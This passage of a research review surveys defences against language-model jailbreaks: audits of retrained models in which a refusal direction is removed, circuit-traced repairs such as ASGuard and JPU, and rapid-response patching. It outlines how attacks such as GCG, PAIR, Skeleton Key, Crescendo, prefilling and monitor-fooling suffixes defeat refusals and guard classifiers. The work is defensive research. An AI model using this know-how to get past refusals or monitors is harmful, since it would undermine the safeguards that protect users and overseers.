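Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, went further and tested a causal account of refusal. They compared prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", to find attention heads that respond to the harmful word. Removing those heads weakened other heads that help to produce a refusal. They then strengthened the whole pathway by scaling its weights, without any training. The share of safe responses under GCG rose from 43.2% to 69.7% on average across six models, with a loss of 1.7% in accuracy on standard tests. About 30% of responses were still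 unsafe, and the account explains more about how a model refuses than about how a jailbreak prevents refusal.

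## Audits of retrained models: does the weakness remain?

If a retrained model stops more text attacks, retraining may have removed the weakness they exploited or only blocked the routes that researchers tested. The success rate of text attacks falls in both cases, so it doesn't show which one happened. Researchers can check more directly by removing the refusal direction from the retrained model's activations and sending it plain harmful requests. If the model answers, its refusals still depended on that direction.

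These audits suggest that ordinary retraining often leaves much of the dependence in place. However, the results vary widely with how researchers find the direction, and only one audit has traced a successful text attack to the remaining weakness.

### Removing one direction

Yu and colleagues ran this audit in 2024 on the models from their ReFAT comparison. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for harmful requests after the researchers set the refusal score to its average for harmless requests.

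| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | 44.6% | not tested |
| LAT | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |
| CAT | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

On Llama-3-8B, LAT cut the average ASR of four text attacks by nearly half, but it cut the ASR in this audit by only 16%. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut the text-attack ASR by 62% and the audit ASR by 21%. Adversarial training thus made these models much harder to jailbreak with text but left most of their dependence on one direction intact.

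The two measures can also rank defences differently. On Gemma-7B, plain refusal training did better than CAT in the audit but let through more than twice as many text attacks. A defence that does well in an audit therefore still needs testing with real jailbreaks.

ReFAT trains the model to refuse with this same direction removed, so its low figures show that the training achieved its immediate aim, but not that refusal would survive some other change to the activations. Removing the direction still affected the model's tone. The ReFAT version of Llama tended to open with the same friendly or joking sentence as the original model, then decline the request.

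### A later audit with different results

Coalson and Hong audited four models in 2026 by removing either the difference-in-means direction or one found by optimisation. They found much less dependence on these directions after some kinds of ordinary retraining. The results for Llama-3-8B appear below, with each version's compliance on XSTest.

| Training on Llama-3-8B | ASR, difference in means removed | ASR, optimised direction removed | XSTest compliance |
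|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Augmented refusal training | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| CAT | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| LAT | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Fail-closed | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

The figures for LAT roughly agree with the 2024 audit, but those for CAT do not. CAT's ASR was 36.5% in 2024 and is 0.0% or 13.5% here, even though removal did far more damage to the untreated model than it had in 2024. The two groups used different judges and different versions of the removal, and may have used different CAT models, but nobody has worked out which of these differences matters.

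Over-refusal may explain part of CAT's good result. CAT turns down 82% of harmless prompts that look risky, so it may keep refusing without the direction simply because it refuses so much. The same may be true of augmented refusal training. The fail-closed model's result is more impressive because it did about as well in the audit while answering 92% of those prompts.

DeepRefusal did worse than both of these methods, even though it is the only one of the three that trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction. A likely reason is that it computes the direction once, before training, and the finished model may depend on a different one.

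Across all four models and both directions, the average ASR was 2.5% for fail-closed alignment, 5.5% for CAT, about 12% for DeepRefusal and augmented refusal training, and 22.4% for LAT. So we can't say that adversarial training in general leaves the weakness in place. LAT often does, while CAT may remove most of it but causes a lot of over-refusal.

### A borrowed direction can do more damage

An audit that removes the wrong direction can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original chat model, one with adversarial training on its embeddings, and one with LAT applied at the fourth layer. For each version, they computed a refusal direction at layer 14 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They then removed either the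 version's own direction or one computed from another version, and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Refusals, own direction removed | Refusals, original model's direction removed | Refusals, LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Higher figures in this table are better. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to the removal of its own direction. The comparison with embedding training is good evidence for this, with LAT at 16.9% and embedding training at 38.1%, but the gap between LAT and the original model is small and the confidence intervals overlap.

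The last column shows that removing the LAT model's direction reduced refusals in the other two versions more than removing their own directions did. An audit that removed only each model's own direction would have wrongly ranked the embedding-trained model as the most robust of the three, because it still refused 38.1% of requests. With the LAT model's direction removed instead, it refused only 13.7%, and the LAT model was the most robust.

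LAT also concentrated refusal in fewer directions inside the model, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more. They split the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts into perpendicular components, ranked by how much of the variation each explains. The top two explained about 74% after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. This may be why removing LAT's refusal direction is so effective.

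These results cover one model from 2023 and conflict with the later audit, in which removing a direction from a LAT version of Llama-2-7B gave an ASR of only 3% to 7%. Abbas and colleagues used a version of LAT that searches for any damaging change to the activations, while Coalson and Hong used a newer one that searches for changes leading to particular harmful answers. Coalson and Hong's model complied with only 10% of XSTest prompts, so it may have passed the audit partly by refusing almost everything sensitive.

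### What fail-closed alignment leaves inside

Fail-closed alignment tries to give a model several ways to refuse, so that it still refuses if one is disabled. To test this, Coalson and Hong cumulatively removed the ten directions found during training from the finished Llama-3-8B model. The attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. When they did the same to a variant trained with only the newest direction removed in each round, the rate climbed steadily from 0% to 97%.

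The variant had also learned several directions that could cause refusal: five of its ten, when added to the activations, each made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. The full method also produced five. Having several such directions is evidently not enough. The model must also be able to refuse using one direction when the others are missing, and only the full method trains it to do so.

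The 1% figure has the same limitation as ReFAT's result, because the model was trained to refuse without these directions. When Coalson and Hong searched the finished model for a new direction and removed only that one, the ASR was 17.0% (see the table above), higher than after removing all ten old directions. The untreated model's ASR was 93.0% in the same test, so most of the dependence had gone, but not all.

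They also measured how strongly each direction is active when the model reads a jailbreak. For plain harmful requests, the first five directions had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with the model's activations, at least twice the level for harmless requests. GCG lowered all five similarities by only 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. No tested attack suppressed all five directions, which fits the idea that the directions that remain active keep refusal working.

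The last five directions, half of those the method found, barely activate on any kind of prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in some non-linear way that a search for single directions can't detect, but they haven't tested this. They also acknowledge that they can't fully explain why their method works.

Other tests inside the model gave mixed results. Coalson and Hong switched off "safety neurons", the small set of units that matter for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. Three of the four untreated models reached an ASR of at least 85% while losing less than 8% in general accuracy. After fail-closed training, reaching that ASR lowered general accuracy by about 19%. But when the researchers wrote the first few words of a harmful answer into the reply, the fail-closed Llama-3-8B model completed it 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, so a model that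 passes the removal audit can still have another serious weakness.

### Adversarial training can move the weakness

Experiments with R2D2 provide some evidence that adversarial training changes the old mechanism. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Mistral-7B with R2D2 and another with ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. At several points in each run, they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal, excluding any whose removal noticeably changed the model's replies to harmless prompts. They also tested GCG attacks, some generated in advance and others regenerated against the model at that point in training.

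| R2D2 training step | ASR, fixed GCG | ASR, regenerated GCG | XSTest refusals | Harmless requests answered at least partly | Layer of best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 23 |
| 100 | 0.0% | not tested | 100.0% | not tested | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 86.7% | 0 |

Early in training, R2D2 resisted attacks only because it refused everything. As it became useful again, attacks began to succeed, and testing with the fixed attack badly underestimated its vulnerability. Meanwhile, the best direction moved from a late layer to the earliest one. This move doesn't explain R2D2's robustness, because ordinary fine-tuning produced it sooner, by step 50, and that model's attack success rate was 57.8% at step 500.

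R2D2 did not spread refusal over more directions. Lan and colleagues measured this using effective rank, which is 1 when all the differences between harmful and harmless activations lie along one direction and rises as they spread out. It stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 throughout both the R2D2 and ordinary fine-tuning runs. The amount of rotation didn't track robustness either. By the end, the main directions had turned by up to 53 degrees under ordinary fine-tuning and 43 degrees under R2D2.

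Removing the best direction from the late R2D2 models had the opposite effect to that in the other audits. At step 500, the fixed attack's ASR fell from 25.0% to 0.3%, while XSTest refusals rose from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing three directions at that layer brought the ASR to zero, but XSTest refusals rose to 96.8% and the model gave at least partly helpful answers to only 38.3% of harmless requests. The removed directions seem to have helped the model comply with both harmful and harmless requests.

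ASR may also have fallen partly because the fixed attack is fragile. Its strings work on a particular model, and almost any change to the activations can break them. Lan and colleagues did not regenerate the attack after the removal, so the result isn't evidence of a better defence. They also studied only one model and one training run of each kind. Their work shows that an auditor can't assume the direction will stay in the same layer, or that removing it will always weaken refusal.

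### Why retraining may recreate the weakness

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a simple explanation for why refusal collapses into one direction, which is that most refusals in the training data start with the same words. When the model learns the first token of a refusal, the gradient at the last layer (the adjustment signal for its activation) is

*g* = *Wp* − *w*ᵣ

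where *w*ᵣ is the vector for the correct first token, *p* is the list of probabilities the model currently gives to every token, and *W* holds the vectors for all of them. If every refusal begins with "I", the term *w*ᵣ is identical in every example, and training pushes all harmful requests in much the same direction.

A simple measure of variety in refusal openings is 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of refusals that start with the most common first token. It equals 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 16 if refusals are split equally among 16 first tokens.

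To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Across runs, he varied the number of different first tokens in the training refusals from 1 to 16. He stopped each run when the model first refused at least 60% of the questions. The more varied the first tokens, the fewer refusals the model lost when he removed the refusal direction.

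Patching may therefore strengthen the direction that the jailbreak suppressed, if engineers attach the same stock apology to thousands of variations on the con man prompt. Varying the apologies would take almost no extra work. But Labunets did not test text jailbreaks or the removal of several directions, and thinks varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

He also compared published versions of OLMo-2 from successive stages of training. The refusal direction was already present after supervised fine-tuning. It hardly changed in the later stages, but removing it had a larger effect. Those stages were general training rather than responses to a jailbreak, so this is only indirect evidence about patches.

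Some of a model's weaknesses may predate its safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models built from the same base had nearly identical weak points, with a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The gap was almost the same with a different collection of safety data.

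A patch doesn't replace the base model, so it may leave these inherited weak points in place. The study did not test this directly, because none of its models received extra training on successful jailbreaks.

### Can a prompt reach what remains?

A leftover weakness matters immediately in a model with public weights, because an attacker can remove the refusal direction without a jailbreak prompt. Users of a hosted model can only send text, and there may be no text with the same effect.

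Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved under certain assumptions that almost surely no prompt can produce exactly the same internal state as steering, which alters a model's activations directly. They therefore warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts. But a jailbreak can work without reproducing that exact state, as long as it weakens refusal enough to get an answer.

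The audit by Coalson and Hong gives some idea of how often the leftover weakness matters in practice. These four retrained models depended most on the removed directions, with the ASR averaged over both directions.

| Model and training | ASR with direction removed | Average ASR of six text attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, LAT | 46.8% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 37.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, augmented refusal training | 32.5% | 39.6% |
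| Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal | 26.8% | 1.8% |

Only one of the four was easy to jailbreak with text. The other three may have a weakness that no prompt can trigger, or the six attacks may have missed the prompts that trigger it.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue for taking the second possibility seriously. There are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so testers can't try every prompt, and the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. They recommend altering a model's activations or weights to test it under more stress than it will face in use, as engineers do with buildings.

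One study tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Models whose knowledge was easier to recover by altering activations or fine-tuning the weights also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks that the training had not used. Fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best text attack, so its estimate of the risk from text attacks was more likely to be too high than too low.

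That estimate can be very cautious. Representation rerouting lowered the model's score on a biology test from 70% to 26%. The best text attack raised the score only to 28%, while the best attack on the activations or weights raised it to 66%. A developer who saw only the last figure would conclude that the defence had failed, though it had held against every text attack tested. The correlation also comes from experiments on removing knowledge, and may not hold for refusal.

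Restoration tests would give stronger evidence. Coalson and Hong ran one on the Gemma-2-9B model in the table, and FlipAttack stopped working once they restored the leftover direction. They report no such test for the LAT models, and Lan and colleagues did not check whether their regenerated attacks worked through the direction that had moved. A more demanding audit would search for prompts that suppress the leftover direction, rather than use attacks designed for other purposes.

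## Case studies: repairs built from the traced cause of one attack

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment are based on a general account of how models refuse. Some researchers have instead taken a single jailbreak, traced the parts of the model it works through, and repaired those parts.

A precise diagnosis finds the components that one attack depends on and shows that changing them changes the outcome. It doesn't guarantee a broad repair, which would stop attacks that nobody studied while building it. If the con man prompt works through ten attention heads that no other jailbreak uses, engineers can find and fix all ten and still have a patch for only one prompt.

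### Tracing the change-of-tense jailbreak

Many models that refuse a harmful request will answer it when the user rewords it as a question about the past. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) traced this jailbreak in four open models and built a repair from what they found.

They started with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, and had a language model reword each one 20 times. They then separated the requests where the past tense turned a refusal into an answer from those that the model refused in both tenses. For each pair of prompts, they estimated how much every connection inside the model contributed to the difference in output. The score for the connection from component *u* to component *v* is

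score(*u* → *v*) = Δ*z*ᵤ · *ḡ*ᵥ

Δ*z*ᵤ is the difference between *u*'s outputs on the past-tense and present-tense prompts. *ḡ*ᵥ measures how strongly the model's final output responds to a change in *v*'s input, averaged over 100 steps between the two sets of activations. A connection therefore scores highly if the tense changes what passes along it and that change affects the model's final output.

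Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections and then dropped the weaker ones. This left a circuit, a small part of the model that accounts for the behaviour. Finally, they looked for attention heads that appeared in the circuits only when the jailbreak had worked. In Llama-3.1-8B, 11 of the 1,024 heads met this condition. The other models had between 7 and 10 such heads.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers tested the heads by setting their output to zero. The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points when they zeroed random heads. The heads contribute to the jailbreak, but in every model most of the successful attacks still worked without them.

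It is also unclear what the heads do. Park and colleagues suggest that they detect the past tense and signal that the question is about history, which overrides the refusal. The best head in Llama distinguished past from present 77% of the time, but some others did worse than chance. Intervening only on the heads most sensitive to tense also worked less well than intervening on the whole set.

### Turning the heads down, then retraining

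ASGuard doesn't remove the heads. It multiplies each number in a head's output by its own scaling factor:

*H*′ = *H* ⊙ *s*

Scaling multiplies each number in an attention head's output by its own factor, so factors of (0.5, 1, 0) turn an output of (2, −1, 4) into (1, −1, 0). Training adjusts only these factors, to make the model more likely to refuse past-tense prompts. On Llama, scaling alone cut the attack success rate from 42% to 13%. On Gemma-2-9B, it also cut the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 72.2 to 50.3.

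Park and colleagues therefore added preventative fine-tuning. They hold a stronger set of scaling factors fixed, train the model's own weights so that it refuses, and then remove the factors. Weakening the vulnerable route is meant to force the model to learn another way to refuse. ASGuard suppresses something that undermines refusal, while ReFAT does roughly the reverse by removing something that supports it.

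In a new trace of the Llama model after the repair, 10 of the 11 heads were no longer in the jailbreak circuit. Two heads that had appeared in both successful and failed attacks were now part of it. The repair thus changed the route that successful attacks take through the model, but did not stop every attack.

### Results on four models

The table shows the ASR of the past-tense attack and then the share of difficult but harmless requests each model refused. The two fine-tuning rows are ordinary patch-and-retrain, with past-tense refusals making up 5% or 30% of the training data. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

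| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% / 28.9% | 51% / 12.9% | 38% / 70.5% | 28% / 43.5% |
| Traced heads set to zero | 29% / 34.7% | 41% / 14.6% | 34% / 73.6% | 22% / 45.1% |
| Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21% / 50.8% | 47% / 38.8% | 0% / 89.0% | 21% / 57.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3% / 80.3% | 0% / 98.5% | 0% / 94.9% | 8% / 91.8% |
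| DPO | 38% / 33.2% | 49% / 15.0% | 37% / 66.8% | 25% / 48.3% |
| Steering towards refusal | 41% / 29.7% | 46% / 12.8% | 34% / 70.7% | 22% / 43.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% / 84.8% | 47% / 13.1% | 36% / 71.1% | 20% / 43.1% |
| RepBend | 11% / 77.9% | 30% / 12.2% | 27% / 84.7% | 23% / 42.8% |
| Scaling only | 13% / 66.2% | 37% / 42.6% | 26% / 72.4% | 17% / 48.8% |
| ASGuard | 8% / 66.8% | 8% / 70.5% | 19% / 88.0% | 9% / 69.2% |

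ASGuard sharply reduced the ASR on three models and halved it on Gemma, while MMLU scores moved by at most 0.2 points. But Llama refused more than twice as many of the harmless requests as before, and Qwen more than five times as many, which doesn't support Park and colleagues' description of the repair as "surgical". The requests are deliberately hard, so the increase on ordinary ones would be smaller.

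ASGuard still has a better trade-off than heavy fine-tuning. On OLMo, fine-tuning with 30% refusals reached almost the same ASR as ASGuard but refused 91.8% of the harmless requests, compared with ASGuard's 69.2%. On Gemma, fine-tuning with 5% refusals stopped the attack completely at about the same over-refusal as ASGuard, but MMLU fell to 43.1. The researchers tried only two mixtures, and one in between might have done better. If over-refusal rises roughly linearly as ASR falls between those two mixtures, one that matched ASGuard's ASR on Llama would refuse about 72% of the harmless requests, only five points more than ASGuard. On Qwen and OLMo, the same calculation gives a difference of 18 to 20 points in ASGuard's favour.

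Park and colleagues rank the defences by an overall score, on which ASGuard comes first on three models and third on Gemma. The score averages the drop in ASR with a second figure, which averages three parts: refusing more toxic prompts, not refusing more harmless ones, and keeping the MMLU score. Only one part penalises over-refusal, so the separate figures are a much better guide than the ranking. A model that refused every request but kept its MMLU score would get 54.3 on Llama, compared with 52.9 for ASGuard. It would also beat ASGuard on Gemma and OLMo and tie with it on Qwen.

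As a control, Park and colleagues ran the whole procedure on Llama with ten random heads from outside the circuits. The past-tense attack's success rate fell to 5%, slightly lower than with the traced heads, but the model refused 89.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 66.8% with the traced heads. Finding the right heads therefore wasn't necessary to stop the attack, but it did reduce refusals of harmless requests, though the evidence is one run on one model.

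### ASGuard on other attacks

The tracing, training and main test all used requests from JailbreakBench. The main test therefore covers, at best, the easiest grade of unseen attack, which is a new wording of a known jailbreak.

Park and colleagues also applied the method to two other attacks on Llama, GCG and LogiBreak. LogiBreak restates requests in formal logic. They traced each attack separately and found four heads for GCG and two for LogiBreak. Only one of these six heads was among the 11 found for the tense-change attack. The table compares the repairs with fine-tuning on the same attack.

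| Attack and repair | ASR | Harmless requests refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no repair | 15% | 28.9% | 88.5% |
| GCG, fine-tuning | 2% | 2.3% | 66.1% |
| GCG, ASGuard | 1% | 59.5% | 96.7% |
| LogiBreak, no repair | 30% | 28.9% | 88.5% |
| LogiBreak, fine-tuning | 0% | 1.6% | 59.3% |
| LogiBreak, ASGuard | 13% | 64.9% | 97.1% |

Here the ordinary patch stopped the reported attack about as well as ASGuard or better, and it made the model refuse far fewer harmless requests. But it also made the model refuse fewer toxic prompts than before. ASGuard pushed the model towards refusing nearly all sensitive requests.

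In a separate "out-of-domain" test, Park and colleagues report an ASR of 1% for GCG and 15% for LogiBreak on Llama models trained with ASGuard. They don't specify which attack the repair was built from. If it was the change of tense, the repair generalised to new attack families. But the tense repair shares one head with GCG and none with LogiBreak, so a shared cause in those heads would be unlikely to explain the result. The model's greater readiness to refuse would be a simpler explanation.

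### Strengthening the heads that resist an attack

Sometimes the best repair targets something other than the components an attack exploits. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak that makes the model treat a harmful answer as already begun. They suspected a conflict between the model's basic tendency to continue text and its training to refuse.

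To find the heads involved, they swapped activations one head at a time between a prompt that the model refused and a jailbreak version with the same content, and measured how much the output changed. They then set each of the ten most influential heads to zero. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it raised the attack success rate (ASR), and a continuation head if zeroing it lowered the ASR.

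The table gives the ASR on Llama-2-7B for three sets of harmful requests. In each case the researchers altered three heads.

| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 24.0% | 58.0% |
| Continuation heads set to zero | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Safety heads multiplied by five | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |

Zeroing random heads made almost no difference, so the diagnosis has good causal support. But removing the continuation heads stopped only a minority of the successful attacks. Amplifying the safety heads worked better, although the attack doesn't exploit those heads. On JailbreakBench, amplifying two of them worked slightly better than amplifying three (14% versus 16%), so the effects don't simply add up.

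Deng and colleagues then asked the models whether requests were harmful. Llama-2 recognised 89.0% of harmful requests, but only 51.5% after they removed its safety heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying the safety heads fivefold lowered the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, whereas amplifying heads that detect harm should have raised it. The researchers think that Qwen's heads produce refusals, and that amplifying them made the model answer "No" regardless of the question. A developer therefore couldn't apply the explanation for one model to the other, even for the same jailbreak.

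They tested no other attack and did not measure how often the altered models refused harmless requests. They also judged success by matching phrases in the first 32 tokens of each reply, which can count a useless reply as a jailbreak.

### Broader repairs from less precise explanations

Two other defences start from several jailbreaks instead of one and cover more attacks, but they are somewhat less precise. Neither includes an explanation of why a given prompt worked, which LOCA is designed to provide.

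Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, propose a steering method called CC-Delta. It uses jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in a template without changing the request's own words. For each prompt, the method compares the activations at those words with and without the wrapper. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into tens of thousands of features, and the method looks for features that change consistently. It ranks feature *f* by

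*R*_f = |median(*d*_f)| / (std(*d*_f) + *ε*)

where *d*_f is the change in the feature from one prompt pair to the next, std is its standard deviation, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature ranks highly if the wrapper shifts it by a similar amount every time. While the model runs, CC-Delta pushes the top features back towards their values for the plain request.

The researchers chose features using five wrappers and 2,020 prompt pairs. They then tested CC-Delta on one wrapper they had left out and on six attacks that rewrite the request, a kind of attack the method can't use for training. The results therefore show how well the defence transfers to attacks outside the training set. On all four models, CC-Delta balanced safety and ability better than two methods that steer ordinary activations.

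Assogba and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack they call adaptive because it responds to the model's replies. It doesn't meet the hardest grade because it wasn't designed with knowledge of CC-Delta. The table shows safety scores under PAIR, where 100 means no harmful content. In the two CC-Delta columns, no single measure of knowledge, instruction-following or fluency may fall by more than 10 points in one and 25 in the other. The last column shows scores for an off-the-shelf OpenAI filter that screens the prompts.

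| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, up to 10 points lost | CC-Delta, up to 25 points lost | Prompt filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 39.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 39.4 |

The generic filter does better on every model if the developer can accept only a small loss of ability, but CC-Delta does better on three models if a larger loss is acceptable. The comparison leaves out the filter's false alarms, which would be a drawback in practice. Latent adversarial training (LAT) was also competitive. On Qwen, it scored 79.5 across the 12 fixed attacks, compared with 70.4 for CC-Delta at the 10-point limit, and reduced the model's ability less. On Llama, however, it badly damaged fluency.

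Assogba and colleagues suggest that the transfer to other attacks means their features reflect the jailbreak mechanism rather than the format of the prompts. The features are hard to interpret. Among the top 25 for Llama, one responds to text about free speech and assembly, which might be relevant, but others respond to musicians, health drinks or Java code. All 25 activate less strongly inside a jailbreak, and 19 do not activate at all. Effective steering often took tens or hundreds of features. Once the features are chosen, CC-Delta also reduces to adding one fixed vector to the activations, so its success is as hard to interpret as that of the vectors Ball and colleagues subtracted.

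### Tracing inside a training loop

In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) combine tracing with adversarial training. They began with a model that other researchers had trained to forget harmful knowledge. In its middle layers, successful jailbreaks mostly activated parameters that this training had not targeted. In later layers, the jailbreaks' internal routes converged with that of a plain harmful request.

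JPU repeats three steps:

1. Draw from a pool of 200 attacks, keep those that still work on the current model, and create variations of them.
2. Start from the word "Sure", a typical opening for a harmful answer, and trace backwards to find which connections promote it under attack but matter little for ordinary text.
3. Train the top 0.05% of these connections to produce refusals and to bring the activations closer to those of safe replies. A separate loss on ordinary text preserves the model's abilities.

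On a mixed set of about 70,000 jailbreak prompts, JPU cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 21.2% to 4.4% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 16.4% to 12.2% on Llama-3-8B. The best competing method reached 8.2% and 14.1%, respectively. JPU also reduced refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts, from 28.8% to 22.4% on Llama-2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% on Llama-3. ASGuard increased refusals of harmless prompts on a harder benchmark.

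The mixed set is a weak test of unseen attacks, since five of its six attack methods also supplied examples for the training pool. Wang and colleagues' smaller experiment on Llama-2 is better evidence. Training only on attacks disguised as code lowered the ASR of GPTFuzzer, which mutates human-written templates, from 16.4% to 0.6%, and that of AutoDAN-Turbo, which searches for new strategies, from 63.7% to 30.0%. Adding attacks of the same kind as these two to the pool lowered AutoDAN-Turbo's ASR further, to 17.1%. JPU also lowered the ASR of an attack that changes how the model picks words, without altering the prompt, from 19% to 1% on Llama-2 and from 17% to 4% on Llama-3.

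Tracing contributed to these results. When the researchers trained an equal number of randomly chosen parameters instead, the ASR on the mixed set was 20.0%, barely below the untreated model's. But the ASR was 7.7% when they chose important parameters by a simpler method, and 7.9% when they kept the attack pool fixed. Refreshing the attacks mattered about as much as the better tracing, so JPU's success is also evidence for adversarial training. Its tracing rests on the assumption that a successful jailbreak makes the model open its answer with a word like "Sure", so it may miss attacks that get a harmful answer with a different opening.

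### Suffixes that mislead models and monitors

GCG's attack strings are well suited to tracing because researchers can generate many and compare them. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* linked one such string to a suppressed refusal direction in a small Qwen model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traced the effect further, to the model's attention, and reports that suppressing the effect at least halved the success of these attacks with little loss of ability. The repair is useful against this known family of attacks, but whether it also works against jailbreaks in ordinary prose remains open.

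Guard classifiers can have similar weaknesses. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, traced successful attacks on four small classifiers to a few neurons and found related weaknesses in much larger monitors. The paper describes no repair, so nobody knows whether correcting those neurons would protect a monitor or only move the weakness. But after retraining a monitor, a developer can check whether the same few neurons can still change its verdict.

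### Labour and access

Every repair described here requires access to the model's weights or activations. A company that uses a model through a paid service could retrain its own filter, but it couldn't make any of these repairs to the model.

ASGuard takes the most work per attack. Engineers need matched prompts that differ only in the feature under study, a judge to sort successes from failures, and a threshold for deciding which connections count. Park and colleagues chose training settings separately for each model and traced GCG and LogiBreak from scratch, though they used only two H100 processors. Deng and colleagues also needed matched prompts and had to test the candidate heads one by one.

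CC-Delta needs less human judgement because it selects features statistically, so nobody has to interpret them. It does need a sparse autoencoder for the model. Assogba and colleagues used public ones, but the developer of a new model would have to train one first. JPU is mostly automatic once someone has collected the 200 starting attacks, but it has to repeat the tracing throughout training.

ASGuard also works only if engineers can trace the jailbreak to a few components. Park and colleagues warn that this may not be possible for more complex behaviour or for models with a different architecture, and that small models such as Phi-3-mini react too strongly to changes in single heads. Engineers facing a new jailbreak would not know beforehand whether they could trace it this way, so they might spend days trying and still need the patch.

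## Simulated incidents: how fast and how far a patch reaches

The strongest argument for patching is that a good patch makes tracing the jailbreak unnecessary. If a language model can turn one reported jailbreak into a thousand similar ones, a filter trained on them may learn to recognise the whole strategy. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this idea by simulating what happens after a developer discovers a new attack. Their results are two years old, but developers have since used the method on real systems.

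### One example of each attack

In the simulation, the defender sees a few successful examples of each attack strategy. A language model summarises the strategy behind an example, then writes prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation and ran it 1,000 times per strategy. The defender uses these variants and a set of harmless requests to update the defence, then faces new attacks.

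The experiment used six strategies:

- PAIR, the rewording attack from the earlier comparisons
- ReNeLLM, which places the request inside another task, such as completing a program
- Skeleton Key, which asks for a warning label instead of a refusal
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying
- Crescendo, which approaches the request gradually over several turns
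- Cipher, which encodes the request

The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind a guard classifier that screened prompts. Peng and colleagues compared five ways to respond:

- fine-tuning the guard classifier on the variants
- having a language model write text-matching rules that block them
- training a simple classifier on embeddings, which here are vectors that summarise whole prompts
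- showing the guard the five most similar known jailbreaks whenever it judges a prompt
- adding a protective instruction to the end of each user's prompt

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) more than 240-fold on new prompts that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on prompts that used altered versions of those strategies. Text-matching rules also did well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones.

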